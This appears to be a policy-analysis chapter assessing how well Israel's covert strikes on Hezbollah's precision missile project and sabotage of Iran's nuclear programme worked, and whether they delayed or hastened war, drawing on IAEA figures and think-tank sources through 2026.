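Israel bombed its enemies' weapons for about ten years without a full-scale war in the north, but that alone does not show that the bombing worked. Hezbollah's precision missile project is the best test, because Israel considered it a grave threat, aimed strikes at it from 2014 and later published estimates of the result. The strikes almost certainly kept Hezbollah's stock of accurate missiles small until about 2020. They did not end the project, and there is much less public evidence about their effect after the work moved into Lebanon.

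Accuracy matters because most rockets miss their targets. The Hudson Institute's *The New Threat of Very Accurate Missiles* reports that some 4,000 missiles, mostly short-range rockets and mortars, hit Israel in the 2006 war and killed about 53 people, or roughly one for every 75 that landed. A guided missile can hit a chosen runway or power station, so a few hundred might do more military damage than tens of thousands of ordinary rockets.

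Israel deliberately let ordinary rockets through, so the size of Hezbollah's arsenal is the wrong measure of what the strikes achieved. Hezbollah had huge numbers of these rockets, and Modern War Institute's *Hezbollah's Defeat and Hamas's Dogged Resistance* puts its arsenal before the war at up to 200,000. Seth Frantzman, in 19FortyFive's *Israel Is Fighting on 4 Fronts at Once*, correctly says that Hezbollah "kept building its arsenal throughout", but he counts this against the campaign.

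### From whole missiles to workshops in Beirut

Iran began in 2013 by trying to send Hezbollah fully assembled precision missiles through Syria, according to an IDF account summarised by the MirYam Institute, a forum on Israeli policy. Some of the missiles came from factories in Syria. Shelah and Valensi write that Israeli strikes had stopped a significant portion of these attempts by the end of 2015. A complete missile is several metres long and needs a truck or a large aircraft to move it, so an enemy with good intelligence has a fair chance of finding it.

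In 2016 Iran and Hezbollah stopped sending whole missiles and smuggled in only the parts that make a missile accurate, which Hezbollah then fitted to unguided missiles it already had. They also planned to build long-range precision missiles in Lebanon from scratch. This account comes from an article by Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch in Israeli military intelligence's research division, for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Guidance parts are much easier to hide than missiles, and over the decade Israel's reported targets came to include suitcases at Damascus airport.

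Israel's earlier restraint also became a problem, because the workshops probably converted some of the larger rockets it had let through.

Iran's switch in 2016 from shipping finished missiles to a method that needed workshops and technicians in Lebanon is the best evidence that the early strikes worked. Iran would hardly have switched if most of the finished missiles were arriving. Israel had its clearest success against the project when the campaign was smallest. The INSS researchers counted 12 attacks in Syria from 2013 to 2015, compared with 145 from 2018 to 2022, when the effect on the project is much harder to see. The comparison is rough because many of the later attacks had other aims.

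### Lebanon as an immunity area

Before October 2023, Lebanon and Gaza were the main places where fear of retaliation kept Israel from striking freely. Ortal cites both when he argues that the IDF can strike freely only where it is confident of winning the war that might follow. Israeli aircraft could easily have reached Beirut, but Hezbollah's workshops for accurate missiles were safe there because the group had a large stock of ordinary, inaccurate rockets and had said it was ready to fire them.

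Hezbollah's choice of sites further protected the workshops. In September 2018 Netanyahu told the United Nations General Assembly about three production sites, one of them next to Beirut's airport. The Algemeiner (2019), a Jewish newspaper in New York, reported the IDF's statement that Hezbollah's senior members had taken "a deliberate decision" to move the project's centre of gravity into a civilian area in the heart of Beirut.

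Israel now had to either keep striking in Syria alone, where less and less of the important work took place, or bomb Lebanon and risk the war it was trying to put off. Some Israeli spokesmen had called the factories grounds for war, but Israel left them standing. Shelah and Valensi argue that when Israel had to choose between an effective campaign and a safe one, it usually chose the safe one. Hezbollah therefore still got weapons, though fewer than it wanted.

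Israel tried publicly exposing Hezbollah's missile workshops instead of bombing them. At the end of December 2018, Netanyahu said that Hezbollah had shut the exposed sites. In August 2019, Yadlin and Orion wrote that Hezbollah had relocated them and was still trying to produce missiles, and that similar work was apparently under way in Iraq. The exposure probably delayed Hezbollah, but publishing a workshop's location stops being useful once the workshop moves. Israel's best-known attempt to go beyond publicity was the drone attack in Beirut in August 2019, and Hezbollah responded by firing anti-tank missiles.

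### How smugglers and producers adapted

Kaduri explains in a study for INSS that even a few attacks on shipments could have a wider effect, because each strike showed the smugglers in Syria that Israel knew about a route. They often stopped using it, and Iran had to spend time and money finding another. But this also means that Israel kept eliminating the routes it could see, and the traffic moved to routes it could see less well.

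The smugglers also disguised their cargo. When aircraft hit trucks on the Syrian-Iraqi border in January 2023, the Iranians reported that the convoys were carrying humanitarian equipment and fuel. Israel said an earlier convoy hit there was smuggling weapons, and Kochavi had publicly confirmed that strike, but outsiders cannot easily check what any particular truck carried.

In 2022, 8 percent of the attacks hit arms factories in Syria that served Hezbollah, Iran and the Syrian army. Syria and Iran responded by building factories underground. Kaduri also notes that weapons often crossed Syria without Assad's approval or even his knowledge. This was a serious weakness in the plan to make him restrain the Iranians by bombing his airports, because he couldn't stop shipments he didn't know about. She concludes that the transfers continued and that Israel lacked the operational ability to stop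 them.

Michael Milstein, an Israeli analyst whom Shelah and Valensi quote, sees the same pattern over several decades. In his view, Iran and its allies learned from each blow how to deceive and hide better, but did not reconsider whether they wanted the weapons.

### What Israelis concluded about the result

Israeli officials and researchers have made quite different assessments of the campaign, partly because they were assessing different things:

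| Date | Who | Subject | Assessment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Netanyahu, prime minister | Hezbollah's precise missiles | "At most, a few dozen"; Israel had prevented thousands | The Algemeiner |
| January 2019 | Eisenkot, chief of staff | Hezbollah's precise missiles | "Small and negligible numbers"; Hezbollah had hoped for hundreds | Shelah and Valensi |
| 2021 | Major General Tal Kalman | Iran's forces in Syria | Iran had built strategic capabilities, including accurate missiles | Middle East Institute |
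| December 2022 | Kochavi, chief of staff | Iran's plans for Syria | "Disrupted entirely" | INSS |
| 2023 | Shelah and Valensi | The precision project and Iran's presence in Syria | Damaged but not halted | Shelah and Valensi |

Kalman's admission is consistent with Eisenkot's estimate. Kalman was talking about missiles that Iran had placed in Syria, which could open a second front if Israel fought Hezbollah, while Eisenkot was talking about Hezbollah's own stock two years earlier. Kalman's admission is harder to reconcile with Kochavi's claim of complete disruption. But Kochavi listed anti-aircraft weapons, tens of thousands of militiamen and a new Hezbollah on the Golan Heights, and Israel may well have prevented all of these while Iran still got some accurate missiles into Syria.

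Netanyahu was about to face an election, and Eisenkot, the campaign's main architect, was finishing his term, so both had reasons to make the campaign look good. But Shelah and Valensi, who think the campaign has outlived most of its usefulness, call it indisputable that until at least 2020 Hezbollah had far fewer precise missiles than it had planned. That makes the officials' claim more believable. For the years after 2020, they write only that it is unclear how much the stock had grown. They also mention that Hezbollah acquired air defence systems during the campaign, although the campaign's first strike reportedly targeted a shipment of anti-aircraft missiles.

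The campaign's admirers claim little more. Amr Yossef, in his 2021 article for the Modern War Institute, counts "hindering" Hezbollah's acquisition of precision missiles among the campaign's significant successes. In The Times of Israel's *How Israel's 'campaign between the wars' risks further straining ties with US*, Amy McAuliffe, a former assistant director of the CIA for weapons and counterproliferation, says Israel almost certainly stopped or delayed transfers of missiles and guidance kits and so limited the size of Hezbollah's arsenal.

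Admirers and critics therefore mostly agree that the strikes caused a delay, but disagree about how valuable it was. Citrinowicz mainly criticizes Israel for making no political or strategic move to exploit it. He believed that by the time he wrote, Iran and Hezbollah had built strategic capabilities, including precision missiles, in both Syria and Lebanon.

### What the fighting of 2023 and 2024 revealed

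War only partly revealed what weapons Hezbollah had. On 25 August 2024, after months of limited exchanges, Israel struck to pre-empt an attack that Hezbollah was about to launch, but Hezbollah still fired. *Mapping the 25 August Israel and Hezbollah attacks* (2024), by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, records very few direct hits. It judges that the Israeli strike probably prevented a large part of the planned attack, and notes that Hezbollah used no precision missiles.

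Hezbollah may have had too few advanced weapons to spare, which would be evidence that the campaign worked. It may also have held them back to avoid a bigger war, since ACLED found that both sides still seemed intent on avoiding one and that Hezbollah did not try to hit civilians. Or Israel may have destroyed some of them that morning. We can't tell from one limited attack which explanation is right.

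All-out war followed that autumn. *What Is Israel Trying to Accomplish in Lebanon?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Israel won it decisively. Moore (2024), in *Understanding Israel's Campaign to Defeat Hezbollah in Lebanon*, described Israeli air and ground forces destroying Hezbollah's military capabilities and infrastructure across southern Lebanon. It remains unclear how many precision missiles Hezbollah lost.

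Few people had expected this result. Before the war, Israeli commanders had considered Hezbollah a greater threat than Hamas, with 40,000 to 50,000 active fighters, about as many in reserve, and long-range precision missiles among its rockets. The campaign may have contributed by limiting the number of those missiles. But an army that loses its commanders and launchers cannot fire everything it owns, so Hezbollah's weak performance is poor evidence that it had few missiles before the war. Two months of full-scale war also probably destroyed far more of Hezbollah's weapons than ten years of strikes had, mainly because Israel was now bombing Lebanon, where Hezbollah kept them.

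### The supply route after Assad

The ground offensive in which Syrian rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 did the most damage to the supply route. Frantzman points out that Iran's role in Syria had stayed much the same from 2013 to 2023 despite the bombing, and that the rebel offensive removed it. He gives Israel some credit, because the war had badly weakened Hezbollah, one of Assad's main protectors.

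When the Syrian government collapsed, Iran lost a friendly government and the airports and arms factories it had used there. Israel then destroyed hundreds of weapons in Syria, according to Schanzer's *How Israel Can Defend Itself in the Future*. In August 2026 the Arabic news site Alhurra reported that Syria had changed from a corridor that was safe for smugglers, both practically and politically, into a place where the authorities hunted their shipments. The previous month, the Syrian interior ministry had seized a huge shipment of advanced weapons at the Iraqi border. But the new government had not yet dismantled the depots, routes and carriers that the smugglers had built up over the years.

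Lebanon also stopped being an immunity area. After the ceasefire of November 2024, Israel carried out hundreds of attacks on Hezbollah in Lebanon. It pulled its ground troops out of the south in February 2025 but set up five hilltop outposts along the border, and it kept striking even though Hezbollah had stopped its cross-border attacks, as ACLED's *Israel recalibrates its military campaigns* records. Schanzer saw this as the return of the campaign between the wars, now directed at Hezbollah wherever it tried to rebuild.

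Israel could now strike Hezbollah in Lebanon, which it had not dared to do in 2018, but Hezbollah still recovered. On 12 March 2026, after a new war had begun, Hezbollah fired about 200 rockets at northern Israel in one barrage. FDD's Long War Journal (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, judged in April that 15 months of air strikes had "hindered, but didn't halt" Hezbollah's comprehensive regeneration. Shelah and Valensi had reached nearly the same verdict on the earlier campaign.

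The immunity area was therefore not the only reason the strikes fell short. Bombing the Beirut workshops in 2018 might still have worked, because guided missiles are harder to replace than ordinary rockets, and their production lines need specialised equipment that is hard to replace quickly.

### Interdiction in late 2026

The contest over weapons shipments continued after the fighting of 2026 gave way to another ceasefire. In August, Israel's defence establishment reported a significant increase in Quds Force attempts to move weapons through Syria into Lebanon (Israel National News, *Supposed ceasefire*, 2026). In October, Reuters reported that Iran had given Hezbollah tens of millions of dollars to replenish its arsenal and develop explosive drones, and that the movement was struggling to restore its command structure and replace its dead (Ynetnews, *Hezbollah rebuilds drone arsenal with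 Iranian cash, braces for renewed war*, 2026).

In *From a large terror army to a decentralized guerilla threat* (2026), Tal Beeri of the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, argues that Hezbollah is also changing the kind of force it wants. Beeri describes unprecedented damage but also continued investment in recovery. Hezbollah's interest in drones fits this change. An explosive drone can be accurate, and it is generally cheaper than a ballistic missile and easier to assemble out of sight, so Hezbollah may be getting some of the precision it wanted from weapons that are harder to bomb.

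Overnight into 16 November 2026, Israeli aircraft hit a shipment near Janta, on the Syrian-Lebanese border. Xinhua's *Israel says it struck weapons shipment bound for Hezbollah from Syria* (2026) reports that Lebanese television called it the first Israeli strike in the Bekaa region in three months. The IDF, which had stayed silent in 2013, announced this strike and accused Hezbollah of violating the ceasefire. It also said that numerous shipments had passed through Janta before, according to The Jerusalem Post. Smugglers were evidently still using at least one old route, or had gone back to it. Naharnet's *US intelligence believes Hezbollah rebuilding arsenal, active in Syria* (2026) reports that, the same day, unnamed sources told an Arabic television channel that American intelligence had detected growing efforts to rebuild the arsenal and more activity by Hezbollah cells inside Syria.

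### The arsenal that nobody can observe

Measuring the effect of the strikes means comparing the arsenal Hezbollah had, which outsiders know only roughly, with the one it would have had without them, which nobody can observe. Within a few weeks of each other, Netanyahu spoke of thousands of missiles prevented and Eisenkot spoke of a hoped-for arsenal of hundreds. Suppose Hezbollah had 50 precise missiles at the time. The campaign prevented 450 if Hezbollah would otherwise have had 500, and 1,950 if it would have had 2,000. Both calculations also assume that Iran would have achieved its plans if Israel had left it alone, but shortages of money or technical trouble might have slowed the project anyway.

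The number of weapons Israel destroyed doesn't show how many the strikes kept from Hezbollah. If Iran wants 100 missiles to arrive and expects to lose half, it can send 200. Israel then destroys 100, and Hezbollah still gets the 100 Iran planned for. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out shipments that Iran cancels for fear of a strike.

Even the size of the arsenal Hezbollah actually had is uncertain. McAuliffe puts it at 100,000 to 200,000 missiles and rockets before the fighting resumed in 2026, close to the usual estimate from before the 2023 war. If both figures were right, Israel's victory in 2024 would have made little difference to the total. That is hard to believe, and the later figure is more likely an old estimate that is still being repeated.

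McAuliffe writes that Israeli officials would answer that the arsenal would have been much larger without the campaign. They are probably right that it would have been larger, but they could say the same of an arsenal of any size, so their argument can't show how much larger. Shelah and Valensi add that once production had moved to places that were harder to strike, success became difficult to measure even against the campaign's original aim. They want Israel to define an end state for the campaign so that it can judge its progress. Changes in the enemy's behaviour, such as the end of whole-missile shipments in 2016, are better evidence than any count of targets, because Iran had to give something up to make them, but they still can't show how many missiles the strikes kept from Hezbollah.

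## What did sabotage inside Iran do to its nuclear programme?

Sabotage set Iran's nuclear programme back several times, but it never stopped enrichment for long, and Iran answered the later attacks by enriching further and letting inspectors see less. For most of the past two decades the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, reported every few months how many centrifuges Iran was running and how much uranium it had enriched. Nobody outside Hezbollah had a similar count of its precise missiles. The IAEA's figures are good evidence of what repeated covert damage does to a state's technology programme, and this is the part of Israel's record closest to sabotage of an AI project.

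Analysts disagree about whether these operations belong to the campaign between the wars. Amr Yossef, writing for the Modern War Institute, includes the killing of scientists, the wrecking of infrastructure and cyberattacks alongside the strikes in Syria, and attributes most of the attacks inside Iran to the Mossad. Shelah and Valensi define the campaign as a series of strikes that fell mainly in Syria, and treat the raids on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors as single operations of an older kind. Shapira also separates the sabotage in Iran from the campaign, and discusses it with those raids under strategic prevention. The choice affects how successful the campaign looks, because Yossef counts the delay to Iran's nuclear programme among its main achievements. It matters less to whether the campaign is a precedent, since the operations in Iran were also repeated, mostly unacknowledged and short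 of war.

### Stuxnet

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to raise that share to 5 percent or less for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. Getting to 5 percent takes most of the time needed to reach weapons grade. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report November 2024* (2024) estimates that Iran would have needed five and a half months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium, but only a month and a half from uranium enriched to just under 5 percent. A country that has already stockpiled enriched uranium keeps that progress when somebody breaks its centrifuges.

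Stuxnet was a computer worm that broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, by interfering with their control systems. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together. A researcher at a Belarusian security company made it public on an online forum on 12 July 2010, after it had been doing damage for months. According to IAEA reports, Iran had 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz at the end of May 2009 and 3,772 at the end of January 2010. Some of the missing machines would have failed anyway, because Iran's early centrifuges broke often.

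By November 2010 the number of running centrifuges was back up to 4,816. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas had grown from 1,763 to 3,183 kilograms in a year. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in June 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, and that some experts doubted this because enrichment had recovered. Both views are defensible, because Iran took about a year and a half to get back to the number of running centrifuges it had in May 2009, but the surviving machines kept working throughout, so it lost far less than a year and a half of uranium production.

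Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that a weapon as complex as Stuxnet is hard to build, and that cyberattacks add only marginally to the power of states that are already stronger. Many commentators had concluded nearly the opposite, that Stuxnet would let weak states cripple strong ones. Lindsay also argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, meaning that the attacker wants to do some harm but fears the consequences of an open attack. If so, Stuxnet's modest effect is no surprise, since the attackers chose it for its low risk.

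Kello (2013) is more worried. In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, he argues that cyberweapons widen the range of harm that states can do to each other between war and peace, and that this endangers strategic stability. He and Lindsay continued the argument in a published exchange, *A Cyber Disagreement*. Kello's concern doesn't depend on how many centrifuges broke, so the IAEA's figures can't show whether he is right. In a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay no longer treated Stuxnet as a single event, but as part of a series of discreet campaigns over two decades.

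### Natanz and Fakhrizadeh, 2020 and 2021

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Yossef thinks an Israeli cyberattack may have caused it. Iran lost only machines it had yet to install, so the damage affected its future capacity more than its current output. In September Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced a larger replacement hall inside the mountains near Natanz.

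On 27 November, on a road east of Tehran, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence services regarded as the head of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law that ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent and to restrict inspections unless Iran got relief from sanctions. Iran began producing 20 percent uranium in January 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), in February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access to sites and information. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new facilities, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it makes and tests centrifuges.

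Outsiders cannot measure how much the killing itself delayed Iran, because Fakhrizadeh's value lay in what he knew and whom he could organise. The effect of the IAEA's loss of access is easier to trace, since in June 2026 the agency still gave it as the reason it could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

On 11 April 2021 Natanz lost power. According to the account that Yossef follows, a cyberattack had damaged its electrical distribution grid. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet, and within a week it had begun.

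The IAEA's quarterly reports give these stocks for the period, in kilograms of uranium:

| | May 2020 | Aug 2020 | Nov 2020 | Feb 2021 | May 2021 | Nov 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All enriched uranium | 1,572 | 2,105 | 2,443 | 2,968 | 3,241 | 2,490 |
| Enriched to 20 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.6 | 62.8 | 113.8 |
| Enriched to 60 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

The explosion of July 2020 had no visible effect on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The blackout slowed the stock's growth from 525 kilograms in the quarter before it to 273 in the quarter that included it, a loss of about six weeks of production at the earlier rate. The stock shrank later in 2021 only because Iran was feeding low-enriched uranium back into its centrifuges to enrich it further.

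Iran's engineers were also gaining knowledge that they would keep even if an attacker later destroyed the machines. The institute's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report November 2021* describes experiments with enriching in several steps, changes that let centrifuges switch more easily from 5 to 20 percent enrichment, and better recycling of the leftovers from 60 percent production.

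### What sabotage caused and what merely followed it

A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers allowed Iran to hold about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. A year later Iran began to break the limits step by step. By May 2020, before the explosion at Natanz, it held nearly eight times the permitted amount. The American withdrawal therefore explains most of the growth in the total stock, and sabotage explains little of it.

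Iran first enriched uranium to 20 percent in February 2010, during the Stuxnet attack, but this too may not have been retaliation. Nobody had publicly identified the worm yet, and Iran said it needed the uranium to fuel a research reactor in Tehran.

The law of December 2020 had more than one cause. Parliament was already considering a version of it when Fakhrizadeh was killed. The grievance behind it came from the sanctions, and its declared purpose was to get them lifted. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the bill, but the killing probably made it impossible to resist and brought it into force sooner.

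The move to 60 percent enrichment is the strongest evidence that sabotage provoked Iran to escalate. It came two days after the blackout and went well beyond the 20 percent the law required, and Rouhani presented it as an answer to the sabotage. But Iran also had another motive. Talks on restoring the agreement had opened in Vienna the week before, and a stock of 60 percent uranium was something to bargain with. Iran would have been very unlikely to take this step while the agreement was working, and it probably would not have taken it that week without the attack. It is unclear whether it would have reached 60 percent later anyway.

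There is also good evidence that sabotage pushed the programme underground, since Iran said the hall in the mountains would replace the one that had blown up. But Iran already had a reason to build underground because it feared air strikes, and it had begun its enrichment plant at Fordow, inside another mountain, before Stuxnet became public.

Iran could respond in these ways only if it knew it had been attacked. Yossef thinks other operations probably damaged enrichment without Iran detecting them. If he is right, the known cases overstate how provocative sabotage is, because a government that blames its own engineers for a breakdown has nobody to retaliate against. They may also understate how much sabotage delayed the programme. Public evidence is not enough to estimate either effect.

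### The argument about Osiraq

Historians have had much longer to argue about Osiraq, the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), doubts that it caused any substantial delay, mainly because he thinks the reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb.

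The CIA estimated that Iraq's reactor could have produced about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, while Israel estimated 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed between about eight months and five years to get enough for one bomb, and it would have had to hide the work. Reiter explains that the work would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods at a site where French technicians were always present, and that France could have cut off the fuel once it found out.

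Defenders of the raid had less faith in inspections. Iraq did keep IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian bombing raid, using the excuse that the building was unsafe. But some of the French technicians stayed, and the agency later accounted for all the fuel.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. But Reiter writes that Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, a year and a half before the raid. If so, Israel did not create Iraq's ambition to build a bomb, although it may well have strengthened it.

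Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, gives the best reply to both scholars. He concedes that the raid only set Saddam back but argues that this was just enough, because the Gulf War of 1991 and the sanctions and inspections that followed kept him from ever getting a bomb. A temporary delay can be as good as a permanent one if something else ends the programme in the meantime. But Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait and lose a war over it.

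In her Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer expects the effect of an attack to depend on how far the target's programme has got. A state with a small research effort may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state still working towards the full fuel cycle might give up or rebuild. A state that has mastered the fuel cycle, as she thought Iran had, can rebuild quickly, and powerful people at home have a stake in doing so. Attacking it may lead it to build a bomb sooner. She also warns that attacks push programmes underground and give outsiders the false impression that the problem is solved, and she doubts that repeated strikes would be a lasting solution.

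She was writing about air strikes. Covert sabotage destroys less and is easier to ignore, so one would expect it to delay a programme less and provoke a weaker reaction. Events in Iran broadly fit this milder version of her account. Enrichment recovered quickly, reached higher levels and moved to sites inside mountains. But Iran is not known to have built a bomb, even after two open wars, so her most serious warning has not come true so far.

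### Iran's programme in late 2026

When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium by the IAEA's estimate, including 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in an interview cited in PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium* (2025) that the 60 percent uranium was enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. No other state without nuclear weapons was producing uranium enriched to that level.

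Israel and the United States did far more physical damage in 12 days than the saboteurs had done in more than a decade. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials then said the country was no longer enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). Further attacks began on 28 February 2026 and hit several sites, including the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz.

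The uranium itself probably survived. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that between 265 and 287 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 kilograms at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Iran keeps most of it as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. People could move these without heavy equipment if they could get into the tunnels, and American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that a narrow access point at Isfahan would let them in.

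These are estimates, because inspectors have not been back to any of the bombed sites. In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, they visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. They have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began, and still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The effects of sabotage up to 2021 are fairly easy to follow because there are figures for them, but almost none of those figures continue after the open attacks began.

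Iran is also still digging at Pickaxe Mountain, the tunnel complex near Natanz that analysts link to the replacement hall Salehi announced in 2020. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). If that is correct, a large part of Iran's remaining equipment is now at the site hardest to attack.

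Experts differ somewhat on how much capability is left. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), thinks the strikes delayed Iran significantly but left it with the resources to rebuild. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations puts it more strongly, saying the capability is "largely still there". Her judgement makes most sense if it refers to the uranium and what Iran's engineers know, since the wrecked plants cannot enrich anything at present.

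### Did sabotage make open force unnecessary?

Israel and the United States eventually attacked Iran openly despite the sabotage, which at most postponed the attack. The best case for a delay is Stuxnet, since Sanger reported that one American motive for the cyberattack was to persuade the Israelis that they did not need to strike. Shapira writes that Israel came close to bombing Iran's nuclear sites around 2012 but held back because its leaders disagreed and Washington strongly objected. Stuxnet may have helped hold Israel back, though Shapira's explanation does not depend on it.

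The largest reduction in Iran's capability before 2025 came from the 2015 agreement, under which Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and gave up nearly all of its low-enriched uranium. Covert pressure, along with sanctions, may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate. But after the United States withdrew from the agreement, diplomacy did much less to restrain the programme, and sabotage failed to hold it back. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from nothing when Natanz lost power in April 2021 to 440.9 kilograms when the bombing started four years later.

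Israel had followed the same sequence against Iraq. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a plant in France, damaging two reactor cores awaiting shipment to Iraq. According to Reiter, they may also have killed three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981.

A delay can still be valuable if the attacker is stronger, or the target weaker, by the time of the open attack. But the target also uses the time. Iran spent part of it moving equipment and construction under rock, and by September 2026 a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test munitions that might reach deeper than the bombs used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026).

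## Did the campaign put off war or bring it closer?

One of the campaign's stated aims was to postpone the next war. For ten years there was no major war in the north, but between October 2023 and February 2026 Israel went to war with Hamas, Hezbollah and, twice, Iran. The strikes in Syria did not start any of these wars by themselves, but they helped draw Iran, which had long fought Israel through allies, into attacking it directly. It is much harder to tell whether they also delayed the fighting, because the quiet in the north began years before the first strike.

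### Clashes with Iran, 2018 to 2023

Until 2018 Iran did not attack Israel with its own forces, even after the strike near Quneitra in 2015 killed one of its generals. On 10 February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. An Israeli helicopter shot it down, and Israeli jets bombed its control vehicle at an air base near Palmyra. Syrian anti-aircraft fire then hit one of the jets, an F-16, which crashed in northern Israel. Both crewmen ejected, and one was badly injured. It was the first warplane Israel had lost to enemy fire since 1982. Within hours Israel bombed about a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets.

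In April a strike on the same base killed seven Iranians. Iran, Syria and Russia blamed Israel. Shortly after midnight on 10 May, the Quds Force fired about 20 rockets at Israeli positions on the Golan Heights and hurt nobody. In Operation House of Cards, Israel bombed dozens of Quds Force sites and Syrian anti-aircraft batteries. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, counted at least 23 dead. Shelah and Valensi describe the rockets as a reply to House of Cards, but the IDF said at the time that it was responding to the rockets. Whichever came first, the April deaths had already given the Quds Force a reason to retaliate.

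Israel clearly won this exchange, and the result may have deterred Iran from trying again on that scale. The Quds Force fired at the Golan twice in 2019, with only a few rockets or missiles, and again hurt nobody. But Iran kept sending weapons, and it later retaliated against Israel in places where the Israeli Air Force was less of a threat.

One of those places was the sea, where Israel had attacked at least a dozen vessels bound for Syria since 2019, most of them carrying Iranian oil, officials told The Wall Street Journal in March 2021. That month an explosion damaged the *Shahr-e-Kord* in the Mediterranean, and in April another damaged the *Saviz*, an Iranian spy ship, in the Red Sea. Similar attacks hit merchant ships with Israeli connections in the same months. In July a drone hit another such ship, the tanker *Mercer Street*, off Oman and killed two of the crew, a Briton and a Romanian.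 Israel, the United States and Britain blamed Iran, which denied it. Israel then carried out fewer attacks at sea, so Iran's retaliation seems to have worked better there than on the Golan.

From 2022 Iran's allies also attacked Americans. Shelah and Valensi count five attacks that year on US and coalition bases in Syria, apparently in response to Israeli air strikes, and four more in the first part of 2023. In March 2023 one attack killed an American contractor, and American aircraft bombed militia sites in return. The militias wanted the Americans out of Syria anyway, so Israel's strikes may have affected when they attacked more than whether they wanted to. But if these were reprisals, Iran had found a way to make Israel's main ally suffer for Israel's strikes.

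### From a consulate to open war

On 1 April 2024, while Israel was fighting in Gaza and exchanging fire with Hezbollah, an air strike destroyed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed several senior officers of the Revolutionary Guards. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strike, counterstrike* (2024), this was routine for Israel's targeting officers, who had ordered scores of such killings with little visible reaction from Tehran. Two weeks later Iran attacked Israel from its own territory for the first time, launching more than 300 missiles and drones. Israel, the United States and Jordan shot down nearly all of them. Nobody died, though shrapnel badly wounded a young girl. On 19 April Israel reportedly hit an air defence system in central Iran, and both sides then stopped.

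Raz Zimmt, an Israeli expert on Iran, told The Christian Science Monitor that Israel had assumed for years that only an attack on Iran's nuclear facilities would provoke direct retaliation. Every strike that Iran ignored seemed to confirm this. But those strikes had hit depots, convoys and officers in the field, so Israel could not learn from them how Iran would react to an attack on a building it regarded as its own territory. Mairav Zonszein of the International Crisis Group blamed both Israeli intelligence and the politicians for failing to foresee the consequences. Israel probably made this mistake partly because the campaign had succeeded for so long.

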